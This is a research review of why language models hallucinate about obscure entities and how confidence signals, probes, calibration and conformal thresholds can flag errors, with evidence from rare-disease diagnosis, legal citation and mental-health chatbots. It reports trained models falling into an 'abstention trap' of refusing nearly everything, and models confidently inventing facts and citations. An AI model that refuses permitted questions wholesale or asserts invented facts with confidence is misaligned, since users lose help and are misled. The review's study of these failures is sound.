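A model may also answer a question about a name it doesn't know, depending on the kind of question. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 200 subjects for each of 15 kinds of question and put the questions to four small models. One model placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States, and another answer placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. But when asked for the father of the made-up Emily Brown, Gemma-7B replied that it had no information.

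Lu and colleagues suspected that the difference depends on how models represent each kind of fact. For some kinds, a single formula can convert the activations for any subject into something close to the activations for the answer:

answer ≈ W × subject + b

The formula uses the same W and b for every subject. Lu and colleagues fitted such a formula to real examples of each kind of fact, and rated a relation as more linear if the formula worked better on held-out examples. The formula gives an output for any name, including an invented one, so a model that uses something like it could easily produce a plausible country for a building that doesn't exist.

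The more linear a relation was, the more often the models invented an answer. The correlation across the 15 kinds of question ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model. It was 0.90 in a model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion, so the pattern isn't confined to very small models.

This doesn't prove that linearity causes the invented answers. A question about a country also has fewer plausible answers than one about somebody's father, and Lu and colleagues could only partly separate the two explanations. They also didn't measure the familiarity signal, so the models may have registered the names as unknown and answered anyway.

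The same structure seems to help with real subjects. When the models answered questions about real entities, they were more accurate on more linear relations. This fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that popularity makes little difference to accuracy on questions about which country something is in. A guess that is often right about an obscure real place is false if the place doesn't exist, but it sounds plausible in both cases. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may need stricter checks on evidence before answering questions of this kind.

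### The half-known entity

A half-known entity is familiar enough for a model to attempt an answer but not familiar enough for it to answer correctly. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which held back the default refusal. Suppressing those features strongly enough made Haiku decline. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

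Brzezinka's *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of the four Bielik models, shows that the gap between recognition and knowledge can be wide. In every model, a probe separated 42 famous Polish athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Brzezinka then asked each model five times who each famous athlete was, and had another language model grade the answers.

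| Model | Athletes with all five answers correct | Athletes correct under a more lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Bielik 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model could distinguish famous athletes from invented ones about as well as the largest, but it could provide far less information about the famous ones. Small models usually identified the athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict standard somewhat exaggerates the problem because it also failed some answers that a length limit had cut short. The lenient standard accepted those answers but still counted an invented major achievement as an error.

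A reader who recognises Lewandowski's name and profession may trust the false title that follows. The familiarity signal does not reveal the error either, because it correctly indicates that the model knows the athlete well. Predicting which answers about these famous athletes would be right was much harder than spotting invented names. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 for the largest model, but results varied across models and grading standards, and in one case it did no better than chance.

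Ferrando and colleagues discarded every entity that was neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, so their results don't cover half-known entities. They did find a separate feature that was more active before wrong answers, but its AUROC for predicting errors was only 0.73. The feature also responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

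Recognizing a name without knowing the relevant facts may also explain why HalluHard's models tended to decline questions about invented items but give false answers about obscure real ones. Gemma-4-12B doesn't fit this pattern, since it declined more often on obscure athletes than on invented ones, but with 42 in each group the difference could be due to chance. The same problem could arise outside biography, for example when a model recognizes a common drug but doesn't know about a little-documented interaction. None of these studies tested such a case.

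### Asking the same question several times

Semantic entropy looks for doubt in a model's answers instead of its activations. A program asks the model the same question several times, allowing some randomness, and groups together the answers that mean the same thing. It then calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose a model gives a footballer's birthplace five times. If it names Warsaw every time, H is 0. If it names Warsaw three times, Kraków once and Gdańsk once, H is 0.95, and five different cities give the maximum of 1.61. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

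In the study with ten popularity bands, Brzezinka compared this method with the probe on two tasks, spotting invented names and predicting which real entities a model would mostly get wrong. These are the AUROC scores for three of the models:

| Model | Invented names: probe | Invented names: repeated sampling | Wrong answers: probe | Wrong answers: repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
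| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The probe was clearly better than repeated sampling at spotting invented names. For Qwen3, repeated sampling did no better than chance, probably because the model had so little information about the real entities that its answers about them varied as much as its answers about invented ones. Neither method was clearly better at predicting wrong answers. Qwen3 was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 real entities, so the scores for predicting its wrong answers are very uncertain.

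The table leaves out Gemma-4-12B because the grader usually marked its refusals as correct, which makes its scores for wrong answers misleading. Those scores, 0.41 for the probe and 0.76 for repeated sampling, would make the probe look like it had failed.

The probe and repeated sampling performed almost equally as filters on Bielik-11B. Without a filter, the model was mostly wrong about 84% of the names in a test set where a quarter of the names were invented. Averaged over every possible cut-off, the error rate among the names kept was 70.1% with the probe and 69.7% with repeated sampling. Because the model was right about so few names, even a perfect ranking would have lowered the average only to about 55%.

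The probe adds very little computation because it reads activations that the model has to compute anyway. It also works before the model answers, so a system can search for information or decline instead of drafting a reply. But it needs access to the activations, which companies seldom give to users of their closed models, and someone has to train a separate probe for each model on labelled examples. Semantic entropy needs only the answers, so a customer can use it on a closed model. Brzezinka's version takes five answers and a call to another model to group them, and it can't give a warning until the model has answered.

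Repeated sampling can catch some errors about half-known entities that the probe misses. If Bielik gives Lewandowski a different invented title each time, the variation shows that it is guessing even though his name is familiar. In Brzezinka's study of famous and invented athletes, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers about the famous ones with an AUROC of up to 0.87. But repeated sampling misses errors that a model makes consistently. A model that links Obama strongly enough with Chicago may name the city as his birthplace every time. When Cheang and colleagues checked whether five answers to each prompt agreed, they could separate correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.84, but from associated errors like this one with an AUROC of only 0.62. They therefore recommend checking such answers against an outside source.

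## Can a model's doubt be turned into a reliable warning?

A model's activations often contain information about what it doesn't know, but its stated confidence reflects little of this. Telling models that wrong answers will be penalized doesn't help much. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), leading models that were told this still typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions. Researchers have therefore tried training models to express their doubts.

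Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model answer questions and give each answer a confidence p between 0 and 1. A right answer earned 2p − p² points, and a wrong one lost p² points. If the model's true chance of being right is q, it can expect

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

points. This is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by reporting its true chance. With a 30% chance of being right, it can expect to gain 0.09 points by stating 30% and to lose 0.27 by stating 90%.

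The researchers tested the trained model on five sets of factual questions, many of which require combining several facts. The share of its wrong answers with a confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% before training to 3.2% afterwards. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, fell from 0.357 to 0.036, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 24.5% to 27.4%. The training barely changed the model's internal representations, which suggests that it mainly taught the model to report a signal it already had.

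In a second experiment, the model learned to insert a marker into its reasoning when it was unsure of a fact. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Training raised the share of wrong answers that came with a marker from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the untrained model had given a final answer in the required format only 59% of the time, so part of this gain may come from better formatting.

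A system can use these signals to decide when to search. The model with trained confidence searched on 48% of questions and got 41.6% right, compared with 28.4% for a baseline that always searched.

### Training on questions the model mostly gets wrong

Developers can also reward a model directly for refusing, but the right balance is hard to find. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 for each refusal made a search model refuse 99.9% of the time.

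*KARL* (2026) describes how a model can fall into an "abstention trap". A common training method samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every reply is either wrong or a refusal, the refusals score higher and are reinforced. Once the model only refuses, all its replies earn the same reward and it stops learning. Questions about obscure subjects are likely to produce many groups like this.

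The opposite problem arises when the model never refuses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a stricter threshold then lowers every reward in the group by the same amount, so the comparison between replies does not change and the model learns nothing from it.

Guo and colleagues didn't report results for obscure subjects separately. The nearest test comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained the small model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with five different confidence rewards and then tested it on 16 benchmarks, including PopQA. They found that models initially state a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies. Since a model learns only from the confidence levels it tries, it has few expressions of doubt to learn from.

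Their remedy was a preliminary stage of training on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale. The model attempted each question 50 times, and the target for each attempt was halfway between its overall success rate and the result of that attempt. If 20 of the 50 attempts were right, the right ones got a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. These are the PopQA results for one of the five rewards:

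| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Confidence reward | 21.3% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Preliminary stage, then confidence reward | 21.2% | 0.32 | 0.77 |

The training halved the calibration error, but it didn't add to the model's knowledge and hardly improved how well the model ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. An error of 0.32 is still large. The error was 0.36 on WebQuestions, which doesn't single out obscure subjects, so obscurity may not be the main reason. The move from mathematics to factual recall could explain much of the error.

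PopQA also mixes popular and unpopular subjects, and Wang and colleagues give only the overall figures. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) divides PopQA by popularity to evaluate another training method, which raised accuracy by an average of 12.3 points for the most popular quarter and 7.0 for the least popular, but the paper does not measure confidence. None of these studies establishes whether training makes a model's confidence more trustworthy on obscure subjects.

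Calibration alone is easy to repair. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reduced calibration error on PopQA from 0.618 to 0.029 without training the language model. It compared stated confidence with actual accuracy on a set of labelled questions and rescaled the scores to match. For example, if answers given with 90% confidence are right 20% of the time, the system replaces 90% with 20%. This makes the confidence scores far more accurate but doesn't change the answers.

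### The most that a warning can achieve

Suppose a model's first diagnosis is right for 46 of 1,000 patients, and a hospital wants to flag the 100 diagnoses most likely to be right. Even with a perfect confidence score, at most 46 of those 100 would be right.

In general, let p be the model's accuracy on all N cases and c its coverage. The flagged group contains cN cases. It can't contain more than pN right answers, because no others exist, so

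selective accuracy ≤ min(1, p/c).

In the example, p is 4.6% and c is 10%, so p/c is 46%. To reach a target accuracy τ at coverage c, a model needs an accuracy p of at least τc. If a hospital wants to flag a tenth of its patients and have half of the flagged diagnoses be right, it needs a model with an accuracy of at least 5%.

This ceiling applies to any method that leaves the answers unchanged, including stated confidence, probes, repeated sampling and rescaling. Training can raise the ceiling only by making more answers right. If a system has 21% accuracy on PopQA and 90% of its released answers must be right, it can answer at most 23% of the questions, however well it ranks them.

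The bound is decades old. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a first check on whether a model's confidence could ever be useful, and applies it to rare diseases.

### 2,000 patients

The researchers drew a random sample of 2,000 cases from a public collection of 10,374 patient records. Each record lists a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and the confirmed diagnosis. They sorted the cases by how common the disease is, and 939 were ultra-rare, meaning the disease affects fewer than ten people in a million. Each model received only the list of findings and returned five possible diagnoses in order, with a confidence for each.

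A hospital could run the study's eight small models on its own computers. On less rare diseases, seven of them put the right diagnosis first in 33% to 41% of cases, and the eighth, Yi, did so in 7%. None reached 5% on ultra-rare diseases. The table includes four of these models, plus one specialised for medicine and two much larger ones from DeepSeek. The last column gives the highest possible accuracy if the system flags 10% of ultra-rare cases.

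| Model | Less rare | Ultra-rare | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% | 16% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 7.2% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% | 100% |

The 22.4% figure makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro look slightly better than it is, because the model returned a usable answer for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and the other 90 were harder.

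A few well-known diseases also make the fall look steeper than it is. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for 35% of the less rare cases in the full collection. When every disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases is only about 10%, and it falls by a factor of two to six instead of nine to 25. Their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases stays below 5% either way.

A disease can be rare among patients without being rare in medical writing, and the study can't fully separate the effects of the two kinds of rarity. Comparing diseases with similar numbers of published cases in the collection left the gap almost intact, but one such comparison had only 13 pairs. Jiang and colleagues also cite another research group that found no decline in accuracy with prevalence, but found that accuracy depended on how often PubMed, an index of medical papers, mentions a disease.

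### Two ways for a warning to fail

The small models remained badly overconfident about ultra-rare diseases. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's calibration error rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. Yet its stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.905. Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC was 0.509, barely better than chance.

Another common signal is the average probability a model assigns to the words in its answer. For Qwen-32B, this signal had an AUROC of 0.79 on less rare diseases and 0.36 on ultra-rare ones. A value below 0.5 means wrong diagnoses usually scored higher than right ones, so a system that relied on high scores would have done worse than one that picked cases at random. A hospital that had tested the signal only on less rare diseases would have had no reason to expect this.

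Qwen-32B shows why even a good confidence ranking may not be enough. Its highest confidence level covered about 140 ultra-rare patients, and it diagnosed 16% of them correctly. Those roughly 22 patients were more than half of all the ultra-rare cases the model got right. A better confidence score would therefore help only a little, because the model has too few correct diagnoses to select.

Llama's problem is different when the flag covers only 2% or 3% of patients, because its confidence is a poor guide to which of its diagnoses are right. It has more right answers than the flag needs, so its ceiling is 100%, but only about 11% of the diagnoses it was most confident about were right. The same failure explains why discarding low-confidence recommendations did so little in Ravikumar's shopping tests, where about half of the recommended toys were real.

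When a model can't identify its right answers, developers can train its confidence or look for a better signal, such as a probe. When it has too few right answers, they need a more accurate model, a search tool or a less demanding goal, such as flagging fewer patients. They could also count a case as a success if the right disease is anywhere in the list of five, which raises Llama's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases from 4.6% to 8.4% and its ceiling from 46% to 84%. Four of the eight small models then pass the check for 50% accuracy at 10% coverage, though their confidence may still not be reliable enough to reach that target.

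The confidence of more accurate models can serve as a useful flag. Among the tenth of ultra-rare cases where the DeepSeek models were most confident, 69% to 79% of the diagnoses were right, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. These figures assume that ties in confidence are broken in the models' favour. If ties are broken at random, accuracy reaches 50% in only one of the three combinations of model and reasoning mode.

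### Why a specialised tool did better

The researchers also built a search tool that compares a patient's findings with written profiles of 8,553 genetic diseases, giving more weight to findings that occur in few diseases. The tool ranked the right disease first in 25.6% of ultra-rare cases, not far below its 31.4% on less rare ones. Because it uses the profiles instead of relying on memory, its accuracy depends less on how much people have written about the disease.

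Its best confidence signal was the gap between its first and second choices. The score of the first choice alone is misleading because it rises with the number of findings on the patient's record. Suppose a patient with many findings has scores of 50 and 49 for the two best matches, and a patient with few findings has 15 and 8. The second patient's first choice stands out more clearly, despite its lower score. Written out, if each disease's score is a part b that is the same for all diseases plus a part r of its own, then

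(b + r₁) − (b + r₂) = r₁ − r₂,

and b disappears. Among the 10% of ultra-rare cases with the highest raw scores, 45.8% of the tool's diagnoses were right. Among the 10% with the largest gaps, 81.0% were.

Exomiser, a tool that clinicians already use, benefited in the same way when it ranked genes from the findings alone. It was right in 13.3% of ultra-rare cases overall and in 29.0% of those with the largest gaps. But b can contain evidence about whether the right answer is among the candidates, so the gap is the wrong signal for deciding that. When Jiang and colleagues removed documents from a scientific search task, the raw score was better than the gap at showing whether any relevant document remained.

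The tool's true accuracy is very uncertain because the patient records and the disease profiles are not independent. One account created 98.7% of the records, and the same curator wrote many of the profile entries, often from the same papers. The tool was right in 49.4% of ultra-rare cases with no correction, and in 25.6% after excluding profile entries whose only source is the paper that describes the patient. A stricter check, which excludes every entry that paper supports even if other papers support it too, lowers accuracy to 5.2%. Under this check, only 12.3% of the diagnoses with the largest gaps are right, and the tool is much less accurate than DeepSeek.

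The strict check is probably too harsh, since it also removes genuine medical knowledge. On 243 ultra-rare cases from three outside collections, the tool was right 23.0% of the time, ranging from none of 27 cases in one collection to 54% in another. Even at 25.6%, its lead over the DeepSeek models could be due to chance. Its lead over the weaker small models holds under every check.

### Patients who never get the flag

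The gap between the first and second choices also grows with the number of findings on record. None of the 217 sampled patients with only one or two findings received the confidence flag, compared with 24.6% of patients with more than 15. Yet the tool was nearly as accurate for patients with one or two findings (19.4%) as for those with eight to 11 (24.0%).

The flag therefore excludes many patients the tool could help. These are likely to be people who are at their first appointment, see a generalist, or are in hospitals that don't routinely record findings in such detail. Correcting the score for the number of findings would reduce this bias, but it would also lower the accuracy of the flagged ultra-rare diagnoses from 81.0% to 70.7%. Patients without a flag still get the list of possible diseases, though clinicians may draw conclusions from the missing flag.

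### When a threshold meets cases it wasn't set for

A hospital has to choose a cut-off for the flag before it sees the patients. Conformal risk control is a standard way to choose one with a guarantee. It tests different cut-offs on labelled cases and keeps the most permissive one that, with high confidence, holds the error rate among accepted cases below a chosen limit. The guarantee extends to new cases only if they come from the same source as the labelled ones.

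Jiang and colleagues estimate that guaranteeing 80% accuracy for a tenth of ultra-rare patients would take about 26,600 labelled cases, because only 2,660 of them would receive the flag. The model also tends to get cases of the same disease either all right or all wrong, so the 939 ultra-rare cases in the sample provide only about as much evidence as 300 unrelated ones.

A hospital will also see patients whose diseases are missing from its labelled cases. When the researchers kept some diseases out of the calibration data and tested the cut-off on them, the error rate exceeded the limit in 11% to 44% of trials, depending on the settings. When they divided patients at random, so that the same diseases could appear in both the calibration and test data, the range was 13% to 23%.

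A cut-off can also fail on familiar kinds of case if their proportions change. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a 10% error limit for small models answering multiple-choice questions. After a moderate change in the mix of questions, the error rate under a single cut-off exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

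They then gave each topic and level of difficulty its own cut-off. On one benchmark, this eliminated the violations in 500 trials for two of the three models, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Every group also needs enough labelled examples, and a disease that has never come up before has none. To be 95% confident that a group's error rate is at most 10%, a developer needs at least 29 labelled answers from that group, all of them correct.

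*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) explains that guaranteeing accuracy for every individual case is impossible without assumptions about the data. Researchers therefore settle for guarantees for groups of cases. In an example from *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a standard method met its target for inventions and landmarks taken together, but not for each category. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) reports more reliable results within groups when the threshold varies with features of the query.

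A threshold that ignores popularity can meet its target overall while failing on obscure cases. If p is below τc for those cases, no threshold will reach the target, and the system needs better answers or a person to check them. Even if p is high enough, obscure cases need their own labelled examples and probably their own threshold.

That requires a way to recognise obscure cases in advance. If a question names a river, a chatbot can look up the river's page views to judge how obscure it is before answering. In diagnosis, the obscure item is the answer, so a hospital can't assign a patient to the ultra-rare group until it knows what the patient has. When Jiang and colleagues applied one cut-off to all patients, 71% of the flagged diagnoses were right. About a third of the flagged patients had diseases of undocumented prevalence, and for them the tool was less accurate still.

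## Are the riskiest queries really the ones evaluators sample least?

Evaluators take their questions from common queries or from convenient sources such as exams and textbooks, so test sets seldom include obscure cases like rare diseases and little-known laws. Models make more errors on these cases, and some of those errors do serious harm. One could argue, then, that the queries evaluators sample least are the riskiest.

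There is strong evidence that models make more errors about obscure subjects, and patchier evidence that tests tend to leave those subjects out. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) cites a review of 41 legal benchmarks published since 2018. Only six covered Latin America, and all six were about Brazil, although Spanish is spoken in eighteen countries of the region. There are also many examples of serious errors in courts and clinics. But to conclude that evaluators sample the riskiest queries least, we would also need to show that serious errors occur mainly in obscure cases, and there is much less evidence for that.

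### What a random test would contain

Suppose one query in 1,000 is high-stakes, and an evaluator draws 1,000 queries at random from real use. On average, one of them will be high-stakes. The chance of drawing none is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%,

so more than a third of such tests would contain no high-stakes query at all. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator needs about 3,000 queries.

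When a system passes every test, the rule of three puts an upper limit on its failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n tests turn up no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 1,000 tests, that limit is 0.3%, so a system that answers a million queries a day could still fail 3,000 times a day.

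The result is even less reassuring about high-stakes queries, which make up only 0.1% of the total in this example. A system could fail on every one of them and stay well under the 0.3% limit. To show that it fails on at most 1% of them, the evaluator needs about 300 high-stakes queries without a failure, and would have to draw roughly 300,000 queries to find that many. Most test sets are far smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts their usual size at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with the billions a day that deployed models process, and proposes a way to extrapolate from small tests.

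The rule also assumes that the evaluator samples at random from the queries the system will face and notices every failure. A test made of exam questions isn't a random sample of those queries, however many questions it has.

### Rare conversations in real use

Some high-stakes queries are this rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users and messages show signs of three kinds of distress. The last column shows the result of the calculation above for the share of messages.

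| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages | Chance of none in 1,000 random messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 90% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 61% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 74% |

ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in 2025, so 0.15% of them is over a million people.

OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement can greatly affect estimates of such rare events. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases.

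An audit of Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, shows how easily a random sample can miss failures. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random from 20,000. Six contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash offered crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues used the rule of three to put the failure rate at no more than 0.5% of all conversations.

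Only about 1% of the conversations involved a risk, so Ash could fail in nearly half of those and still meet that limit. Taken alone, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% among people at risk.

The researchers also used a language model to search all 20,000 conversations, and it flagged 800. Ash's own safety classifier had caught 456 of these, and clinicians confirmed signs of risk in 80 of the rest. In three of the 80, all about self-harm, Ash had offered no crisis resources. A random sample of 600 conversations would have about a 91% chance of missing all three known failures. The search may have missed others, since the language model found all six cases in the random sample, but six are too few to prove much. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash.

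### Errors in lesser-known law

Few messages involve a mental health crisis, but people have written a great deal about such crises. Law is a better place to look for questions that are both obscure and high-stakes. For example, a trial court's ruling may be almost unknown outside the court but still decide whether someone keeps their home.

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four models about randomly chosen US federal cases. The questions ranged from which judge wrote an opinion to what the court had decided. The models are now several generations old, so their overall error rates, from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2, are out of date, but the pattern across courts is still informative. Errors were least common for the Supreme Court, more common for the courts of appeals and most common for the trial courts, where most people's cases begin.

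Dahl and colleagues also ranked Supreme Court cases by how central they are in the citation network. The models made fewer errors on more central cases, but for three of the four models, the error rate dropped sharply only around the top tenth. The models could therefore get a case wrong even if specialists knew it well.

The appeals courts were an exception. Models did comparatively well on the influential courts that cover New York and California, but worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. A court's standing among lawyers is evidently an imperfect guide to how accurately models answer questions about its decisions.

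More recent work finds similar differences between places. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) turned 100 requests for legal help on Reddit into short scenarios and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three leading models from late 2024 to name and summarise a relevant law. Lawyers found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some of these errors were as minor as a wrong subsection number. The gap between cities was wider for major errors, which appeared in 24%, 37% and 46% of answers respectively.

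In Sydney, 39% of the answers that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, contained an error. So did all 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales. Curran and colleagues suspect that the training text contains less about the laws of smaller jurisdictions. Subject matter probably explains part of the difference, since housing questions had the highest error rate in London and Los Angeles too.

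Tenants commonly ask when a landlord must return a deposit, but the question becomes obscure for the model because the answer depends on state law. A test that included the question only for California would seem to cover it, but would not check the model's answers for other states.

Manrique and colleagues tested 15 current models on 1,042 questions about Colombian law, without web search. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. On questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness, where 1 is perfect, and only about half the laws and rulings that models cited were the right ones. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions, which are easier to grade, could miss many of these errors. The study had no matching test of US law, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from Colombian law being less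 well documented.

Precedents may be harder for models than laws. On the Japanese bar exam, 66.9% of the precedents that models mentioned were false or misquoted, compared with 14.8% of the laws, according to *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026).

Newer tests of American case law don't break down errors by how prominent the case is. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models, without search, to name the cases that real judicial opinions had cited. None scored above 7 out of 100, and when models failed, they nearly always named specific cases instead of expressing uncertainty. Some of those cases may have been valid alternatives, since a court doesn't cite every relevant decision.

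In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) address prominence more directly. They had eight generations of ChatGPT models write legal documents from the same 92 prompts. Invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had itself been cited more than 500 times. For the GPT-4o models, that median was as low as 105.

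The same family of models cited the least-known cases and made things up least often, so a better model can use more obscure law without making more up. But the remaining errors are harder to catch. A lawyer will recognise a landmark case and may notice if a model misdescribes it, but has to look up an obscure one.

According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), one public database has recorded 2,203 court cases in which AI hallucinations appeared, and 1,264 of those cases date from 2026. These figures can't show whether obscure law accounts for most of the errors, because the database includes only errors that someone caught. Court filings also have an opponent with a reason to check them, whereas a tenant who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot usually has nobody in that role.

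### When the right answer is hard to find

Tests also leave out obscure cases because someone has to establish the right answer before grading a model's reply. RiDiC excludes rivers with very short Wikipedia pages for this reason. Fan and colleagues took HalluHard's medical questions only from published guidelines so that its claims could be checked. A test built this way can't include questions about diseases too rare to have a guideline.

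Grading is slow even when good sources exist. Two graduate students took around ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten of HalluHard's research answers, because they had to understand the papers first. For the Colombian test, specialists and a legal assistant edited 93% of the questions at least once before approving them. In mental health, experts may not agree on the right answer. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed only 71–77% of the time.

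An evaluator who keeps obscure cases despite thin sources may mistake a correct but rare answer for a fabrication. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law. A program then checked whether each article of law they cited appeared in a collection of citations from court decisions. When the collection covered about 33,000 decisions, 15% to 21% of the models' citations seemed to be fabricated. When it covered 58 million, only 0.1% to 1.1% of the citations in the same answers did.

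Ovcharov looked up the 54 citations that the program had flagged using the smaller collection, and every one was to a real article. Using the larger collection, the program flagged four. Two gave article numbers higher than any in the law they cited, one was to a real article that no court in the collection had cited, and Ovcharov couldn't classify the fourth. The program checks only that an article exists, so a model could still pass by citing an irrelevant one.

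Thin sources support the argument because they explain why evaluators avoid obscure cases. They also weaken it, because some apparent errors in those cases are really gaps in the evaluator's records.

### Dangerous questions that aren't rare

"Riskiest" can mean the most expected harm per query or the most harm in total, and the two can point in opposite directions. For any group of queries,

total expected harm = number of queries × error rate × average harm per error.

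Suppose 1% of queries are obscure and the model gets 40% of them wrong, compared with 5% of the common ones. An obscure query is eight times as likely to get a wrong answer. But out of every 10,000 queries, the obscure ones produce 40 errors and the common ones 495. Errors on obscure queries would have to be more than 12 times as harmful on average to do as much damage in total.

There is little reason to expect such a large difference in general, because many obscure queries are low-stakes. A wrong answer about a painting in a small local gallery will rarely hurt anyone.

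Many dangerous questions are common. In an earlier study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, about one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or conditions. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health. A Gemini model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, and each conversation received the score of its worst answer.

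The median score was 6 in every country, which sounds reassuring. But between 21% and 26% of the conversations scored 3 or lower, which the researchers call high-risk, and more than half of the users had at least one of these. A report of the median alone would have hidden them. (Using the worst answer also means that longer conversations have more chances to score badly.)

High-risk answers were most common on everyday medical questions. Depending on the country and the kind of question, 33–48% of conversations about symptoms or the care of a condition were high-risk, compared with 8–12% of those seeking general health information. Across the four countries combined, about 1.7% of all conversations were high-risk and about health. A random sample of 1,000 would contain around 17 of these, so an evaluator could find them without a targeted search.

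The ratings come from an AI judge, not from clinicians or records of actual harm. One researcher found a specific fault, such as unsafe dosage advice, in all 128 high-risk conversations in a sample, but didn't check for dangerous answers that the judge had missed.

A common question can still be a rare case because of who is asking. Advice on fasting, for example, may suit most people who ask for it but harm someone with an ulcer. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave the judge details that users had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and fitness advice went from being rated among the safest kinds to among the riskiest. The size of the increase is uncertain, because reading a list of someone's illnesses may itself make the judge more likely to rate advice as dangerous. A test that pairs each common question with a healthy, anonymous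 user would still miss this kind of harm.

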